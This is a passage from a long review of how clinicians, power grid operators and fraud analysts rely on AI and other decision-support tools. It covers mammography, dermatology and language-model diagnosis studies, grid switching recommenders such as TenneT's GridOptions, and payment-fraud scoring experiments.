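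A newer experiment, by Taib and colleagues, tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. They looked at the cancer less often and for less time. False alarms from the AI did much less harm, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that readers' specificity stayed good. A radiologist can check a false alarm by examining one marked spot, but to find something the AI missed, she has to search the whole image as carefully as she would without AI. As with a missing sepsis alert, the danger comes from relying on the absence of a warning.

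### Dermatologists who kept their first answer

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite. In this online study, 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. They rated each lesion on a slider from 0 to 100, then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could revise their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that the researchers had set it to be wrong on exactly 5 of the 24 images.

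The advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by only about one percentage point, to 65%, while a dermatologist who copied the AI every time would have scored 79%. They corrected only 10% of their mistakes when the AI was right (relative AI reliance, 139 of 1,384 cases) and kept 86% of their correct answers when it was wrong (relative self-reliance, 487 of 569).

The two measures add up to less than 100%, so they are no evidence that the dermatologists could tell good advice from bad. Their self-reliance was high because they rarely changed their minds. Küper and colleagues did find that right advice moved the slider more than wrong advice, but the effect was very small. The scoring may also hide some useful changes, because it counted answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 80 to 50 on a benign lesion, for example, was still scored as wrong.

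The same data show how misleading the mammography comparison could be. Before they saw any advice, the dermatologists were right on 67% of the images where the AI would be right and 51% of those where it would be wrong. Küper and colleagues had picked the images for wrong advice at random, and these happened to be harder. After the advice, the figures were 70% and 44%. More than half of this final gap was therefore not due to the AI, but without the unaided ratings it would have looked like strong automation bias. Nobody can make this correction for the mammography experiment, because the radiologists gave no unaided ratings. The gap there was much larger, however, so harder images are unlikely to account for all of it.

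The study's design may partly explain the dermatologists' stubbornness. They had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and no patient's health depended on whether they changed it. They also had no way of knowing that they were right only 64% of the time on these photographs, and a dermatologist who believes she is right 90% of the time has good reason to overrule a system that is right 80% of the time.

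### Flags from colleagues and flags from software

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial conducted in real screening, two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged an examination, a panel of radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues compared what happened to these flags.

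| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers among women recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by one radiologist. The same pattern held for examinations with two flags. The radiologists seem to have given a colleague's flag more weight than the AI's, although the AI's better predicted cancer.

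This does not prove that the panel recalled too few women on the AI's advice. The 22% is an average for the 86 women whose images worried the panel most. Recalling AI-flagged women at the same rate as those flagged by one radiologist would have meant about 180 more recalls, and cancer was probably rarer among the women the panel did not recall. Only the cancers that women develop before their next screening will show whether the panel missed many, and the trial team had not yet analysed those. Dembrower and colleagues also acknowledge, in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. If so, the low recall rate need not come from mistrust. A panel that can't see what the software has detected has little basis for judging its advice except the software's reputation.

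*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 260,739 examinations read with AI support in Germany. If a radiologist read an examination as normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these prompts and accepted 1,077, or 48%. The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every eleven prompts shown. German screening uses two readers, so the other reader might have caught some of these cancers anyway. It is unknown how many cancers were present in the examinations where radiologists rejected the prompt.

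The software in the German programme also labelled examinations as normal, and this label may have made radiologists less thorough. Radiologists with AI support found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 examinations that the software classified as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. Without it, they found cancer in 25 of 107,164 such examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000. But the numbers of cancers are small, and the groups may not have been alike, because the radiologists' own reading habits influenced which examinations ended up in which group.

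The best test of whether such effects harm patients is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Sánchez (2026) summarizes the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 under standard reading). If radiologists had missed many cancers because the software did not flag them, this rate should have been higher with AI.

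However, MASAI measures the net effect. Radiologists may have missed some cancers they would have found alone, while the AI helped them find at least as many others. The trial is strong evidence that a good system can improve screening even if doctors rely on it imperfectly. It does not contradict the laboratory finding that individual wrong suggestions mislead doctors.

### Language models as advisers

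A language model can give a diagnosis with a written argument for it. The physician has to check the argument against the patient's history and her own knowledge, because there is no marked region on an image to show her where to look.

The first randomized trial of this kind of advice suggested under-reliance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 for written cases and another only conventional resources. Sánchez reports that the groups scored 76% and 74% respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. Physicians with GPT-4 evidently used little of its knowledge in their answers. They may have rejected good advice, or they may often not have received the advice that produced the 92%, because they had to decide what to ask the model.

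Physicians do change their minds when the advice is ready-made. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing chest pain. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's care and could revise each answer after getting advice from GPT-4. For two questions they read a prepared reply, and for the other two they chatted with the model. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient.

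This trial randomized only which patient a physician saw. Every physician got advice, so there was no comparison group without advice to show how much scores would have improved if physicians had just had a second chance to think. The trial also used a single case and no deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot measure whether physicians would have rejected incorrect advice.

At first, only 12% of the physicians chose to send the patient to the emergency department, which was the correct answer, while 62% preferred a stress test within two or three days. GPT-4 recommended the emergency department during the study, but when Goh and colleagues repeated the question with a version from May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. If the physicians had received that advice and followed it as readily, most of them would have kept their original wrong answer.

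*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested the effect of wrong advice in a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had completed training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. One group's advice was free of errors, while the other's contained deliberate ones. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 people enrolled, and the graders did not know which group each physician was in. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice misled the physicians despite their training. Because the comparison was with error-free advice, the trial shows that wrong advice led to worse answers than right advice but, like the mammography experiment, does not show that the physicians would have done better with no advice.

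*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) is a small online study of how trust in a recommendation can differ from acceptance of it. The participants, 59 nurses and 9 physicians, each read 21 invented cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. In 11 of the cases, the model's advice was deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated how far they trusted it, and then learned whether it was correct.

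The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. They still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Lower trust did not always lead to rejection. Suppose a nurse rates her trust in most correct recommendations at 5.5 and in a doubtful one at 4.7. If she accepts anything above 4, she will accept the doubtful one too, even though she trusts it less.

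The participants accepted wrong advice 50% of the time, even though more than half of the recommendations were wrong and they got feedback and gained or lost points after every case. However, the first four recommendations were all correct, and one of the two groups had only 45 seconds per case. The participants came from a paid survey panel that relied on self-reported professions, and nurses do not usually make diagnoses of this kind. Choudhury and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and make no claim about real clinical care.

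### Losing skill through regular use

All these experiments measure how doctors respond to advice over a short period. Over months or years, advice could also change how well doctors work without it. Researchers call the loss of an existing ability deskilling.

The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopy, an examination in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. Software that marks suspicious spots on the video raises this rate. Sánchez cites two randomized trials in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. The Polish researchers looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after their clinics began using it routinely. The detection rate in these examinations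 fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

If the software caused the whole drop, then in about 6 of every 100 patients, doctors working without it missed adenomas they would previously have found. But the two periods involved different patients, and adenomas are more common in some groups, such as older people. Staffing or workload may also have changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so it can't rule out that detection would have fallen anyway. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a signal that needs testing, not a demonstrated effect. A trial could settle this by giving the software to randomly chosen doctors for some months and then testing all the doctors without it.

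Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Doctors who are used to seeing a marker on the screen may search less actively when no marker can appear. This habit might disappear after a few weeks without the software, whereas a loss of skill would take longer to repair. A single before-and-after comparison can't distinguish between the two.

The consequences also depend on how often doctors have to work without the software. A clinic where it is always available might accept worse unassisted performance in return for better assisted performance. But doctors need much the same skill to judge the software's output as to work without it, so a doctor whose skill declines will probably become worse at noticing the software's errors.

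*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a further risk for trainees, "never-skilling", in which students rely on AI before they have learned to reason through a case themselves. In its example, a student has a language model list the possible causes of breathlessness and so never learns to distinguish heart problems from lung problems. The idea is plausible, but the evidence cited is mainly a correlation between frequent use of AI and weaker critical thinking, which may arise because weaker students use AI more.

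### Who follows wrong advice

Experience seems to protect doctors from bad advice in some studies and to make little difference in others. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the inexperienced ones. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that greater expertise roughly doubled the odds that radiology readers used a language model's advice well. More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, but this did not clearly improve their results. Those with more than five years of experience gained 1.1 percentage points from the advice and the others 0.7, a difference that could be chance.

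These findings are compatible if experience has two effects. It can improve a doctor's own judgement, which helps her recognise wrong advice, and it can make her more confident, which lowers her reliance on both good and bad advice. In mammography, the experienced readers resisted more of the wrong suggestions and did no worse on the right ones, so they were probably better at recognising mistakes. Before advice, the more experienced dermatologists were barely more accurate on the photographs than their junior colleagues (64.1% against 63.5%), so greater skill explains little of their greater independence.

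The most extreme result on experience comes from very little data. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that highlights signs of autism in children's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. But only 21 clinicians took part, and about half of them saw a wrong suggestion, each in a single case, so the two percentages together come from roughly ten decisions.

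A doctor facing a hard case has more reason to want help but is less able to judge whether it is any good. Choudhury and colleagues found that people trusted recommendations less in cases they considered difficult. This may be sensible caution, but their results also show that people often accept advice even when they trust it less.

How easily a doctor can check the advice may matter more. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify. The eye-tracking results fit this pattern, since a missed cancer is much harder to check for than a false alarm. The pattern doesn't explain why the dermatologists mostly ignored the advice, which was only a number on a scale and gave them nothing to check. But they had already given an answer they could fall back on, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment gave only one rating, with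 the suggestion in front of them.

Whether doctors follow advice also depends on what following it requires them to do. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 physicians in Türkiye. Half the X-rays were from patients with air around a lung, which can cause it to collapse. The physicians gave a first opinion, then saw the software's output, which marked the affected area. After seeing the mark, they ordered a CT scan in 211 (62%) of the 339 subtle cases they had first judged normal. The dermatologists, who had also answered first, corrected only 10% of their mistakes.

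A physician can order a scan because she thinks the software might be right, without believing it or admitting that she was wrong. The software in this simulation never made a mistake, so the 62% may partly reflect a readiness to follow any mark. Almost a third of the physicians' paired answers were also logically inconsistent. Still, a physician who orders a scan because of a false mark will usually learn of the mistake before anyone treats the patient, which makes this a safer kind of over-reliance than accepting a wrong diagnosis.

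## Recommendations in power grid control rooms

A grid operator who doubts a recommendation can often test it before acting on it. If software proposes a switching action, she can simulate it on a computer model of the grid to see which lines would carry more or less power. Physicians cannot test a diagnosis this way, so operators should find it easier than doctors to follow good advice and reject bad advice. However, few researchers have measured whether they do, and one of the most detailed studies had a single participant.

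### Preparing for the next failure

Every power line and transformer has a limit on how much power it can carry without overheating, and operators have to keep all flows below these limits. They also have to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one component, a requirement called N-1. (N-0 refers to the grid with everything working.)

Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 240 MW, and each can carry 100 MW. Each line carries 80 MW, so none is overloaded. But if one fails, the other two have to carry 120 MW each, which is 20% above their limit. The grid is insecure even though every reading is normal. The operators have to cut the total flow on these lines to 200 MW before any of them fails.

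Control-room software repeats this calculation for every important component and lists the failures that would cause an overload. Koster's master's thesis, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), describes how operators respond at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Most often they reroute power by changing the connections inside substations, which costs very little. If that isn't enough, they pay power producers to change their output, which is called redispatch. Redispatch also takes time, because the operators have to contact the producers and wait for replies. For short periods they may knowingly accept an N-1 loading of 100% to 120%, which means that the failure of one component could overload another.

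When a limit is exceeded, operators usually have only minutes to respond. North American reliability rules allow at most 30 minutes for the most dangerous violations. According to *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), operators mostly search for solutions by hand, guided by experience, and then check them in a simulation tool. However, Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some critical tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a whole career.

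### The alarm failure of 2003

Operators can't watch every line, so they depend on alarms to notice changes. The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) describes how the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. that day. The operators saw no new alarms, and nothing on their screens showed that the program had failed.

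Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. People outside the control room phoned to report problems, but the operators discounted the reports because their own screens showed nothing wrong. They realised at about 3:42 that the alarms were not working. The task force concluded that, by then, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, but nobody did this. Just before 4:06 another major line disconnected, and within minutes the blackout spread to an area with about 50 million people.

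The alarm program did not use AI, but the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong, as a nurse may when a sepsis model gives no alert. That would have been reasonable if the program had been running. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The task force criticised the company for having no procedure for telling operators about the state of their tools. It also blamed poor tree trimming and weak support from the regional coordinator, so the alarm failure was one of several causes.

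A regular test signal or a visible "last updated" time would let operators tell a quiet grid from failed alarm software. Asking them to be more sceptical would be a poor substitute, because they can't spend every quiet hour wondering whether the alarms are working. An AI recommender needs the same safeguard, since an empty list of proposed actions can mean either that the grid is secure or that the data feed has stopped.

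Too many alarms can be as unhelpful as none. Cassiadoro and colleagues write that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands, and they recommend software that identifies the source and ranks the alarms by importance. This would make a disturbance easier to understand, but operators would depend on the software not to hide an important alarm.

### AI tools in use and in research

AI has entered control rooms unevenly. The table gives a rough picture of the main types of tool.

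| Tool | What the operator gets | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural-network load forecast | Expected demand for each hour | Routine use since the 1990s |
| Decision tree for grid security | A label, "secure" or "insecure" | Mainly research and pilot tests |
| Switching planner based on load-flow calculations | A set of plans to compare | In use at TenneT, with similar tools at other operators |
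| Neural network that proposes switching actions | One or more actions | Research and demonstrations |
| Language-model assistant | Answers and summaries drawn from documents | Pilots |

A load forecaster learns how demand depends on temperature, the hour, the day of the week and recent demand. In 1998, Khotanzad and colleagues reported that 35 utilities in the United States and Canada were using their neural-network forecaster, ANNSTLF. It combines one network's prediction of the load with another's prediction of the change in load, and adjusts the combination as new results come in. Operators get unusually good feedback on these forecasts because they can see the actual demand every hour, and it is much the same whether or not anyone believed the forecast.

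Forecasting where the grid will be congested is harder, because congestion also depends on wind, sunshine and what each producer decides to do. Koster watched TenneT operators consult such forecasts often but check them against weather reports, market prices and live measurements. The forecasts ran only every one to three hours and did not show why a problem would occur. Checking them took effort, but it suggests that the operators weighed the forecasts as evidence instead of simply accepting them.

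Generators can fall out of step with each other within seconds of a fault, and simulating this for every possible fault takes a lot of computing time. Engineers can run thousands of simulations in advance, label each grid state secure or insecure, and train a decision tree to predict the label from a few measurements. They need simulations because real collapses are too rare to learn from. In 2007, Sun and colleagues tested such a scheme on the grid of Entergy, a utility in the southern United States. Operators can also see from the tree's splits which measurements they need to change to make the grid secure again.

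A wrong "insecure" label leads to needless and expensive redispatch, while a wrong "secure" label leaves operators unprepared for a collapse. The tree can also be no more accurate than the simulations it is built on. Simulation remains the standard method, and Cassiadoro and colleagues' general list of critical control-room tools includes contingency analysis and stability simulation but no learned classifier.

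### Learning to run a power network

Most research on AI that proposes switching actions grew out of *Learning to Run a Power Network*, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started. Participants write programs, called agents, that operate a simulated grid. An agent can move lines, generators and loads between connection points in a substation, and it fails if the grid can no longer deliver enough power.

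Many agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) explain in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* that such agents often learn to do nothing. The standard grid layout is satisfactory most of the time and better layouts are rare, so acting seldom earns a reward. De Jong et al. therefore trained neural networks to imitate a slower program that finds good actions through many simulations.

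The neural networks of de Jong and colleagues operated a test grid with 14 substations, far smaller than a national grid. In some tests, lines failed that had not failed in training. Graph neural networks, which take the connections between components as an input, performed better in these tests than an ordinary neural network. Performance on unfamiliar layouts matters because maintenance constantly changes the layout of a real grid. Recommendations for familiar and unfamiliar layouts look the same on the screen, so the operator can't tell when to be more careful.

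*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the competition research, by Marot and colleagues, in which the agent alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. These warnings could help operators check the right cases, provided that the agent's confidence is low when it is about to make a mistake.

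Learned recommenders are attractive mainly because they are fast. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) adapts a method best known for playing chess and Go. Its demonstration suggests actions in less than a second and shows the operator the likely outcome of each, and the operator makes the final choice. Because the grid is simulated, the demonstration does not show how operators would use the suggestions during a shift.

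Language models have so far had a more modest role. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator planned to pilot Genie, a generative AI program from the software company OATI, for work with reports on equipment outages, which engineers otherwise have to search themselves. Operators can check a switching action by simulating it, but not a summary of a report. If the program leaves out a line due for maintenance, an operator will only notice by reading the report or checking the outage schedule.

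### How GridOptions produces a plan

GridOptions, which TenneT developed with the software company Artelys and Delft University of Technology, is among the first recommenders in regular control-room use. It proposes switching plans for the next day. Its first version covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid where cheap land has attracted many solar parks, so power now flows in patterns unfamiliar to the operators.

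Most of its proposals involve busbars, the conductors inside a substation to which lines, generators and customers connect. A switch called a coupler joins two busbars. Suppose a solar park feeds 200 MW into such a substation, and two lines with a limit of 120 MW each carry the power away. The power divides between the lines in inverse proportion to their reactance, a form of opposition to alternating current. If the second line has three times the reactance of the first, the first carries 150 MW and the second 50 MW, so the first is overloaded.

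An operator could open the coupler so that one busbar connects 110 MW of the solar park to the first line and the other connects 90 MW to the second. Both lines would then be within their limits, without any new equipment. But if the first line failed, the 110 MW on its busbar could not reach the grid. GridOptions would reject this split because it requires at least two lines or transformers on each busbar in an opened substation, and here each busbar has only one.

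Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how the program finds its plans:

1. It takes the forecast of production and demand for each hour of the next day.
2. It calculates the power flows for every permitted layout of nine substations, with up to three couplers open, both with all equipment working and after each possible failure. To save time it uses a simplified "DC" calculation.
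3. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits for many hours in a row, so that operators don't have to switch often.
4. It treats each layout at each hour as a point on a map and gives every move between points a cost, based on line loading and the amount of switching. A standard route-finding algorithm then finds the cheapest path through the day. The program repeats this with many different weightings of the costs.
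5. It groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
6. It recalculates these plans with the full "AC" method, in the same commercial simulator that the operators use for their other work.
7. It displays them in a table with the highest line loading and the number of open couplers for each hour. The operator can open any plan, inspect the result of each possible failure, and choose one or none.

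The first deployment ran only the last two steps every day. Calculating a new set of plans each evening would have taken too long, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar plan before using it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month after discussion with them. The shortlist might not include the best plan for a particular day, but operators could learn how each plan behaves. That experience can help them judge how far to trust each plan, not just the tool as a whole.

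Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%. That may not be enough to end the congestion. If the forecast puts a line at 115% of its limit, a 10% reduction leaves it overloaded at 103.5%, while a 20% reduction brings it down to 92%. The 10% to 20% range comes from TenneT's early experience, and Viebahn and colleagues left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article.

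How much a tool can add depends on how well operators already use switching. De Jong and colleagues describe grid operators' use of such measures as minimal. But *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* found that planners in Germany already achieve about 70% of the theoretical benefit in its examples. The full benefit was a 50.7% reduction in the quantity that the optimisation minimises, so even a perfect tool could add only about 15 percentage points in those examples.

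### Whether GridOptions counts as AI

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include TenneT staff, call GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator. The version that Viebahn and colleagues describe calculates, filters and searches, but no part of it learns from data. AI research has long included route-finding and optimisation, so GridOptions is AI in the broad sense, though not in the narrower sense that many people now use. Its developers have suggested using machine learning later to speed up the calculations.

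A neural network can give a bad answer because the present case is unlike its training data, and it may be impossible to find out why. GridOptions is more likely to fail because a forecast or the grid model is wrong, or because its search missed a good plan, and an engineer can recalculate any number it displays. Success with GridOptions is therefore weak evidence that operators would also accept a neural network.

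Leyli-abadi and colleagues classify the tool's use as "AI-assisted full human control", meaning that people carry out every action. They argue that showing the advantages and disadvantages of several plans reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, compared with a single recommendation that the operator can only accept or reject. This is plausible, since an operator who compares plans has to think about why to choose one. But they cite no measurements from TenneT, and an operator in a hurry could still pick the first plan in the table. They also acknowledge that the tool does not directly address trust, and that operators still need measures of its uncertainty and reliability.

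An operator also can't choose a good plan that the tool failed to find. If there are 100 acceptable layouts for each hour, there are 100^24 (10^48) possible plans for a day, too many to check one by one. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) reduce the search by dividing the day into blocks of hours with the same layout. If the layout can change at most twice, there are only 277 ways to divide the 24 hours, and the computer can search for the best layout in each block separately.

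Groeneveld and colleagues' method finds every plan that no other plan beats. One plan beats another if it is at least as good on all four of TenneT's criteria and better on at least one. The criteria are the worst line loading after a failure, the number of open couplers, the number of changes and the hours spent away from the standard layout. For a very congested day on the real Dutch grid, the method took less than three minutes once the power flows had been calculated. It found plans with little switching and no calculated overloads that another search method, which improves plans by trial and error, had missed. They did not compare their method with GridOptions, so it is unclear whether TenneT's operators have been missing such plans too.

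In October 2025, Koster described GridOptions as still at an early stage. TenneT's operators consulted it to compare its options with their own judgement. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, counts 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the United States that use partly developed tools of this kind, but it considers the technology immature.

### A neural-network recommender with one user

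The AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) uses a neural network and a second algorithm to propose a sequence of actions when the failure of a component would cause a violation. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues tested an early prototype in a realistic simulated control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory (*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid*, 2022).

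The only participant was a power systems engineer with a doctorate and experience of real-time control-room work. After training, he worked through six scenarios, each once with ACAT and once without it, on different days. In each trial, which took roughly ten minutes, he had to identify the problem, decide what to do and carry it out on the simulated grid. Without ACAT, he used an operations manual and his own expertise.

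The participant was on average slightly faster without ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant. He often disregarded its advice. On a trust questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5, his mean ratings of ACAT ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 across the components of trust. Judging by heart monitor data, his mental effort rose slightly earlier in trials with ACAT. Wenskovitch and colleagues think this may be because he had to evaluate advice he distrusted.

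The participant had practical reasons for ignoring ACAT. It identified locations by bus number, a label from engineers' models of the grid, but operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before acting on it. ACAT also tended to recommend actions that did not match normal operating procedures, and the participant felt he had not seen enough of the tool to judge its reliability.

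A single participant can reveal problems like these. If an experienced engineer has to look up bus numbers, the developers have a problem to fix and don't need more participants to confirm it. But one person's results can't show how many operators would ignore ACAT or how much they would trust it on average. They also can't show that the tool has no effect on speed, because about a dozen trials would reveal only a large effect. The participant became faster as he got to know the simulated grid, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

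The results don't show whether he was right to ignore the advice, because Wenskovitch and colleagues recorded how long he took and how many actions he tried, but did not assess whether ACAT's proposals would have worked. If the proposals were good, he under-relied on the tool, but if they were as unsuitable as he believed, he relied on it appropriately and his low trust was well calibrated. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that making the system more transparent may not be enough, and that its performance may have to improve.

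TenneT avoided some of these problems by involving operators throughout development. GridOptions uses the same symbols as the operators' existing software to show changes to a substation, and it marks equipment that they can't switch remotely. Cassiadoro and colleagues draw on decades of control-room experience to list similar conditions for acceptance. Among other things, a tool has to solve a real problem, be accurate, give a clear message, be available around the clock and let operators take over if it fails.

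### Checking a recommendation by simulation

A proposed switching action comes with a prediction that certain lines will stay within their limits, which the operator can check in a simulator. She therefore needs to trust only the simulator, not the program that proposed the action. She has probably used the simulator for years and can compare it with live measurements every day. A diagnosis, by contrast, is a claim about an existing condition that the doctor can't see. The doctor can look for further evidence but has no model of the patient in which to test a diagnosis such as pneumonia.

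DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that TenneT's new platform for security calculations is at least ten times as fast on standard tasks. The platform could help operators judge an AI recommender by letting them test more options in the same time, though it is not a recommender itself.

Groeneveld and colleagues warn that a plan can pass the simplified DC check in simulation and still cause trouble with voltage, stability or the devices that protect equipment from faults. GridOptions' second calculation, which uses the AC method, catches some of these problems but not all, and Viebahn and colleagues list voltage and dynamic security among the criteria to add later.

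Operators know about other obstacles that the simulator does not model. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, asked operators whether they would switch to proposed layouts and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into rules for the software. Rejected advice is therefore useful, because such rules can stop the software from proposing layouts that operators would never accept. But an operator may also reject a sound layout just because it is unfamiliar, and turning that refusal into a rule would make under-reliance permanent. Developers therefore need to check operators' reasons before turning them into rules.

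The more serious weakness is that the recommender and the simulator often share the same data. If a forecast is wrong, both can be wrong in the same way, so their agreement does not show that the recommendation is sound. At TenneT, Koster watched the load on one part of the grid rise to 110% and then 120% of the limit, although the forecast had shown no congestion. The operator later found that a facility had declared it would produce 0 MW but was producing 70 MW. A plan based on the declared figure could have passed every simulation the evening before and still failed that day.

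Simulation also worked well in this incident, as the operator used it to test his ideas on live data. He tried two ways of rerouting the power, and the simulator showed that neither would solve the problem. Redispatch would have taken too long. He then tested isolating part of the grid, which would remove the overload but leave that area without protection against a further failure. He accepted this risk for a short time and arranged redispatch with two producers so that the area would not have to stay isolated.

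An AI recommender might find a better option sooner than an operator would. The demonstration based on AlphaZero makes a suggestion in less than a second, but the operator still has to read it, simulate it and often coordinate with other people before switching. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* notes that several operators act on the same connected grid at once, so a colleague's action can make a simulation out of date before anyone uses the result. Koster found that during an overload operators concentrate on the immediate problem and have no time to explore. They may then have to choose between following an unchecked recommendation and falling back on a procedure they already know.

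## Payment fraud and the analysts who review uncertain cases

A fraud analyst usually has about a minute to decide whether a payment is fraudulent, based on the customer's details, the card's history and a model's score. She cannot simulate the payment to find out who is using the card. The software has already handled the easy cases, so the ones she sees are unusual.

### How a payment reaches an analyst

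*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online merchant divides payment review between software and human analysts. A random forest gives each payment a score from 0 to 1000. The software approves payments that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and rejects those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the payments in between, known as the review band, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag. An analyst can approve a payment, reject it, or escalate it to a senior colleague, who may contact the customer.

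Because of this three-way routing, analysts review only about 150 of every 1,000 payments, mainly those on which the model is least certain. The model's accuracy on all payments is therefore a poor guide to how far an analyst should trust it on the payment she is reviewing. She also cannot reliably judge the whole system from her own experience, because she rarely sees the payments that the model handles well.

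Like the Epic sepsis model's score, this score is not a probability. Only about 15% of the payments in the review band, which starts at a score of 500, were fraudulent.

### A score that seemed to make analysts worse

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested whether the score helped the merchant's three analysts. The analysts judged real payments from the review band, sampled so that half were fraudulent. In the first stage they saw only the payment data. The second stage added the score, and the third added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and in green if they lowered it. The lists came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, a tool for tree-based models.

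| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |

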